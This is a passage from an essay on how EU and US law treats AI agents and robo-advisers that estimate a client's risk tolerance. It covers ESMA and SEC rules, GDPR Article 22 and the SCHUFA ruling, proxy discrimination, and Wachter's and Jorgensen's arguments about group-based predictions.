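The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, tells firms in its guidelines not to rely on clients' ratings of their own risk tolerance. It suggests concrete questions instead, such as what the client would do if the portfolio lost a certain percentage of its value. The single 0-to-10 question that Clatterbuck and colleagues favour would therefore be a weak basis for investment advice in Europe. ESMA treats age as useful information, partly because it is relevant to how much risk a client is willing to take, but a firm cannot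 use it in place of the client's answers.

American rules are looser. Regulation Best Interest, in force since 2020, requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in the particular customer's best interest. The broker judges this from an investment profile that includes age, finances, time horizon and risk tolerance, and may still make a recommendation without one of these items if the rest give an adequate picture. Investment advisers fall under a separate law and owe their clients a fiduciary duty. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) expects them to make reasonable inquiries into a retail client's finances, experience and goals.

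American and European regulators have applied these duties to software without writing a new test for it. In 2017 the SEC told automated advisers to consider whether their questionnaires were clear, whether the answers were enough to support the advice, and what to do when answers contradicted each other. ESMA said in 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. In the same year the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American brokers, reminded its members that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. The SEC proposed a special rule in 2023 against conflicts of interest in predictive software, but withdrew it in 2025. The rule would have addressed systems that accurately learn a client's attitude to risk and use it to sell her something, a danger that questionnaires do not address.

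The duty to ask clients about their risk tolerance has gaps. In the EU, a platform that only carries out a client's orders for simple products, such as listed shares, does not have to find out the client's risk tolerance. An agent that picks the shares itself looks much more like a portfolio manager, but the company behind a general chatbot may deny that it is giving regulated advice. In the United States, managers of default retirement funds are allowed to ignore workers' risk tolerance. No comparable duty covers an agent that books flights. Even when clients are asked, their answers may have little effect, as the study of Canadian advisers showed.

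### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

EU data-protection law applies to all kinds of agents. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, and it expressly includes predictions of "personal preferences". An agent that estimates Ana's risk attitude from her gender and age is therefore profiling her, which is often lawful. The stricter Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It probably applies to moving somebody's life savings into shares but not to choosing a restaurant.

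The GDPR allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Someone who hires an agent to invest for her will usually meet the contract or consent condition. The company must then at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A setting that she could neither see nor challenge would hardly satisfy this requirement. The GDPR's extra protection for sensitive data covers race, religion, health and a few other categories, but not gender or age, which developers are most likely to use for a default.

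The Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) explains. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. To predict whether someone will repay, SCHUFA assigns them to a group of people with similar characteristics. It told the woman her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

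If that argument had succeeded, she could have been left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain the lender's decision and the lender could not have explained SCHUFA's score. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, according to the National Law Review. It left a German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

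For an agent, the ruling matters most when the company shares an estimate outside the app. The company has an obvious contractual reason to hold Ana's estimated risk attitude while it uses the estimate to serve her. If it sells the estimate to an insurer that largely relies on it to set her premium, the company itself may have made an automated decision about her, even though it never quoted a price.

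In 2019 Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman found that Article 22 also applied to automated decisions made by the online credit service of the Finnish lender Svea Ekonomi. According to the European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), the service applied an upper age limit without considering applicants' finances. The ombudsman rejected the limit because age alone does not show whether someone is able or willing to pay. The ombudsman also ordered the company to explain the logic of its decisions to the man who had complained.

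These rules may soon change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). One would make clear that a company can rely on the exceptions in Article 22 even if a human could have made the decision instead. Member state governments were still revising the text in June 2026. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complained that they were moving substance from the binding articles to the explanatory recitals, which would leave more to regulators' interpretation. The Article 22 amendment would let a developer automate a first guess with more confidence, but would not help the developer defend refusing to let users correct it.

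### The costs of ignoring the group

Judging every person individually has drawbacks, and they may affect people other than the company. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of male and female customers, and men cost it an average of 120 a year while women cost it 100. If it isn't allowed to charge by sex, everyone pays 110, and women pay an average of 10 more than they cost. Kokott accepted that moving to equal premiums would raise prices for some customers and lower them for others, but she did not think this justified the old system. A careful woman on a low income may still not feel that the ruling protected her.

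Bans can also hurt the group they are supposed to help. Finextra's *Gendered credit scoring increases women's chance of credit acceptance* describes University of Edinburgh research which found that leaving gender out of a credit-scoring model worked against women. Women had repaid their loans more reliably than men, so a model that included gender gave them extra points. The same pattern counted against the Finnish applicant, who was a man. Including gender did not change how well the model predicted, so the lender lost nothing either way.

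When companies are barred from using a trait, they have a reason to look for a proxy. Occupation can restore part of the gap in premiums, just as magazine purchases did for the gap in risk settings. If 80 per cent of this insurer's male customers and 20 per cent of its female ones work in the building trades, it will charge people in the trades 116, even if the work has no effect on claims. A female electrician then pays more than she would under either equal premiums or open pricing by sex, because most people who do her job are men.

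Collecting better facts also costs money. A lender that finances a small online purchase may spend more on checking the buyer's income than it will earn in interest. Schauer's defence of generalisation is strongest in cases like this, where a crude rule saves everybody time and the stakes are small. ESMA's guidelines similarly let firms collect less information for simpler services.

These arguments give little support to a demographic risk setting. Once Ana has answered a question, her gender adds almost nothing to the accuracy of her setting, so women lose very little if the developer leaves gender out. Answering the question is a small burden. Proxies remain a problem for agents that learn from shopping or browsing.

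### Groups that no law lists

Software can also sort people into groups that match no protected trait. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) gives examples that companies already use, such as dog owners, video gamers and "sad teens". Other groups, which algorithms form from mouse movements or web traffic, have no description that a person could understand. Discrimination law in Europe and North America protects members of these groups only if the group can be matched to a protected one, such as women, and Wachter finds that this is rare in practice. The Court of Justice has long resisted adding new protected traits.

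Wachter argues that such groups can be as hard to escape as a trait people are born with, because people cannot change what they cannot see or understand, and the criteria may shift before they work them out. She calls this artificial immutability. Suppose an investment agent starts Ana at 4 because she scrolls slowly, and slow scrollers have tended to choose bonds. If women and men scroll at the same speed, she has no claim for sex discrimination. Nobody has stereotyped her in the ordinary sense either, since there is no popular image of slow scrollers, but the agent has still assigned her other people's attitude to risk.

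Investment law protects Ana better here than discrimination law does. A European adviser has to obtain her own risk tolerance, so it can't substitute a guess based on her scrolling speed or her gender. For agents that book flights or choose insurance, she has only data-protection law, which helps mainly when a decision affects her significantly.

In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, Jorgensen argues that a right to individual treatment allows the use of statistics but forbids placing extra burdens on some people because others like them have broken the law. Jorgensen therefore proposes a test based on three conditions rather than a list of traits. Police and courts may use a predictor only if people can control it, they know that it counts, and the benefits to those who bear any unavoidable burden outweigh that burden. Race and gender fail the first condition, and so does growing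 up in a poor neighbourhood, which a child cannot realistically avoid.

Jorgensen wrote about the state's power to search and imprison people, which an investment app lacks, but the conditions still separate good defaults from bad ones. Ana can't control her gender or age, and the app uses her scrolling speed as a predictor without telling her. She does control her answer to a question about losses, and she can see that the app uses it. The condition about burdens explains why a brief default may be acceptable when a lasting one is not. The benefit to Ana of an app that works immediately may well outweigh a few minutes at the wrong setting. If she stays at that setting for ten years, the default's benefit to other women does not make up for the burden on her.

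The police argument for secrecy is that criminals who know the predictors will avoid them and keep offending. Jorgensen replies that this is a problem only if people can easily change the predictor without changing what it predicts. Students who study for the law-school admission test to raise their scores also get better at the reasoning that law school requires. A developer has even less to fear from disclosure. If Ana learns that the agent treats frequent trading as a sign of boldness, and trades more to raise her setting, she has still told it what she wants, though at needless expense. The exception is a client who exaggerates her risk tolerance to get products that the firm would otherwise refuse her. The firm can look for this by comparing her answers with one another, as the SEC's guidance suggests.
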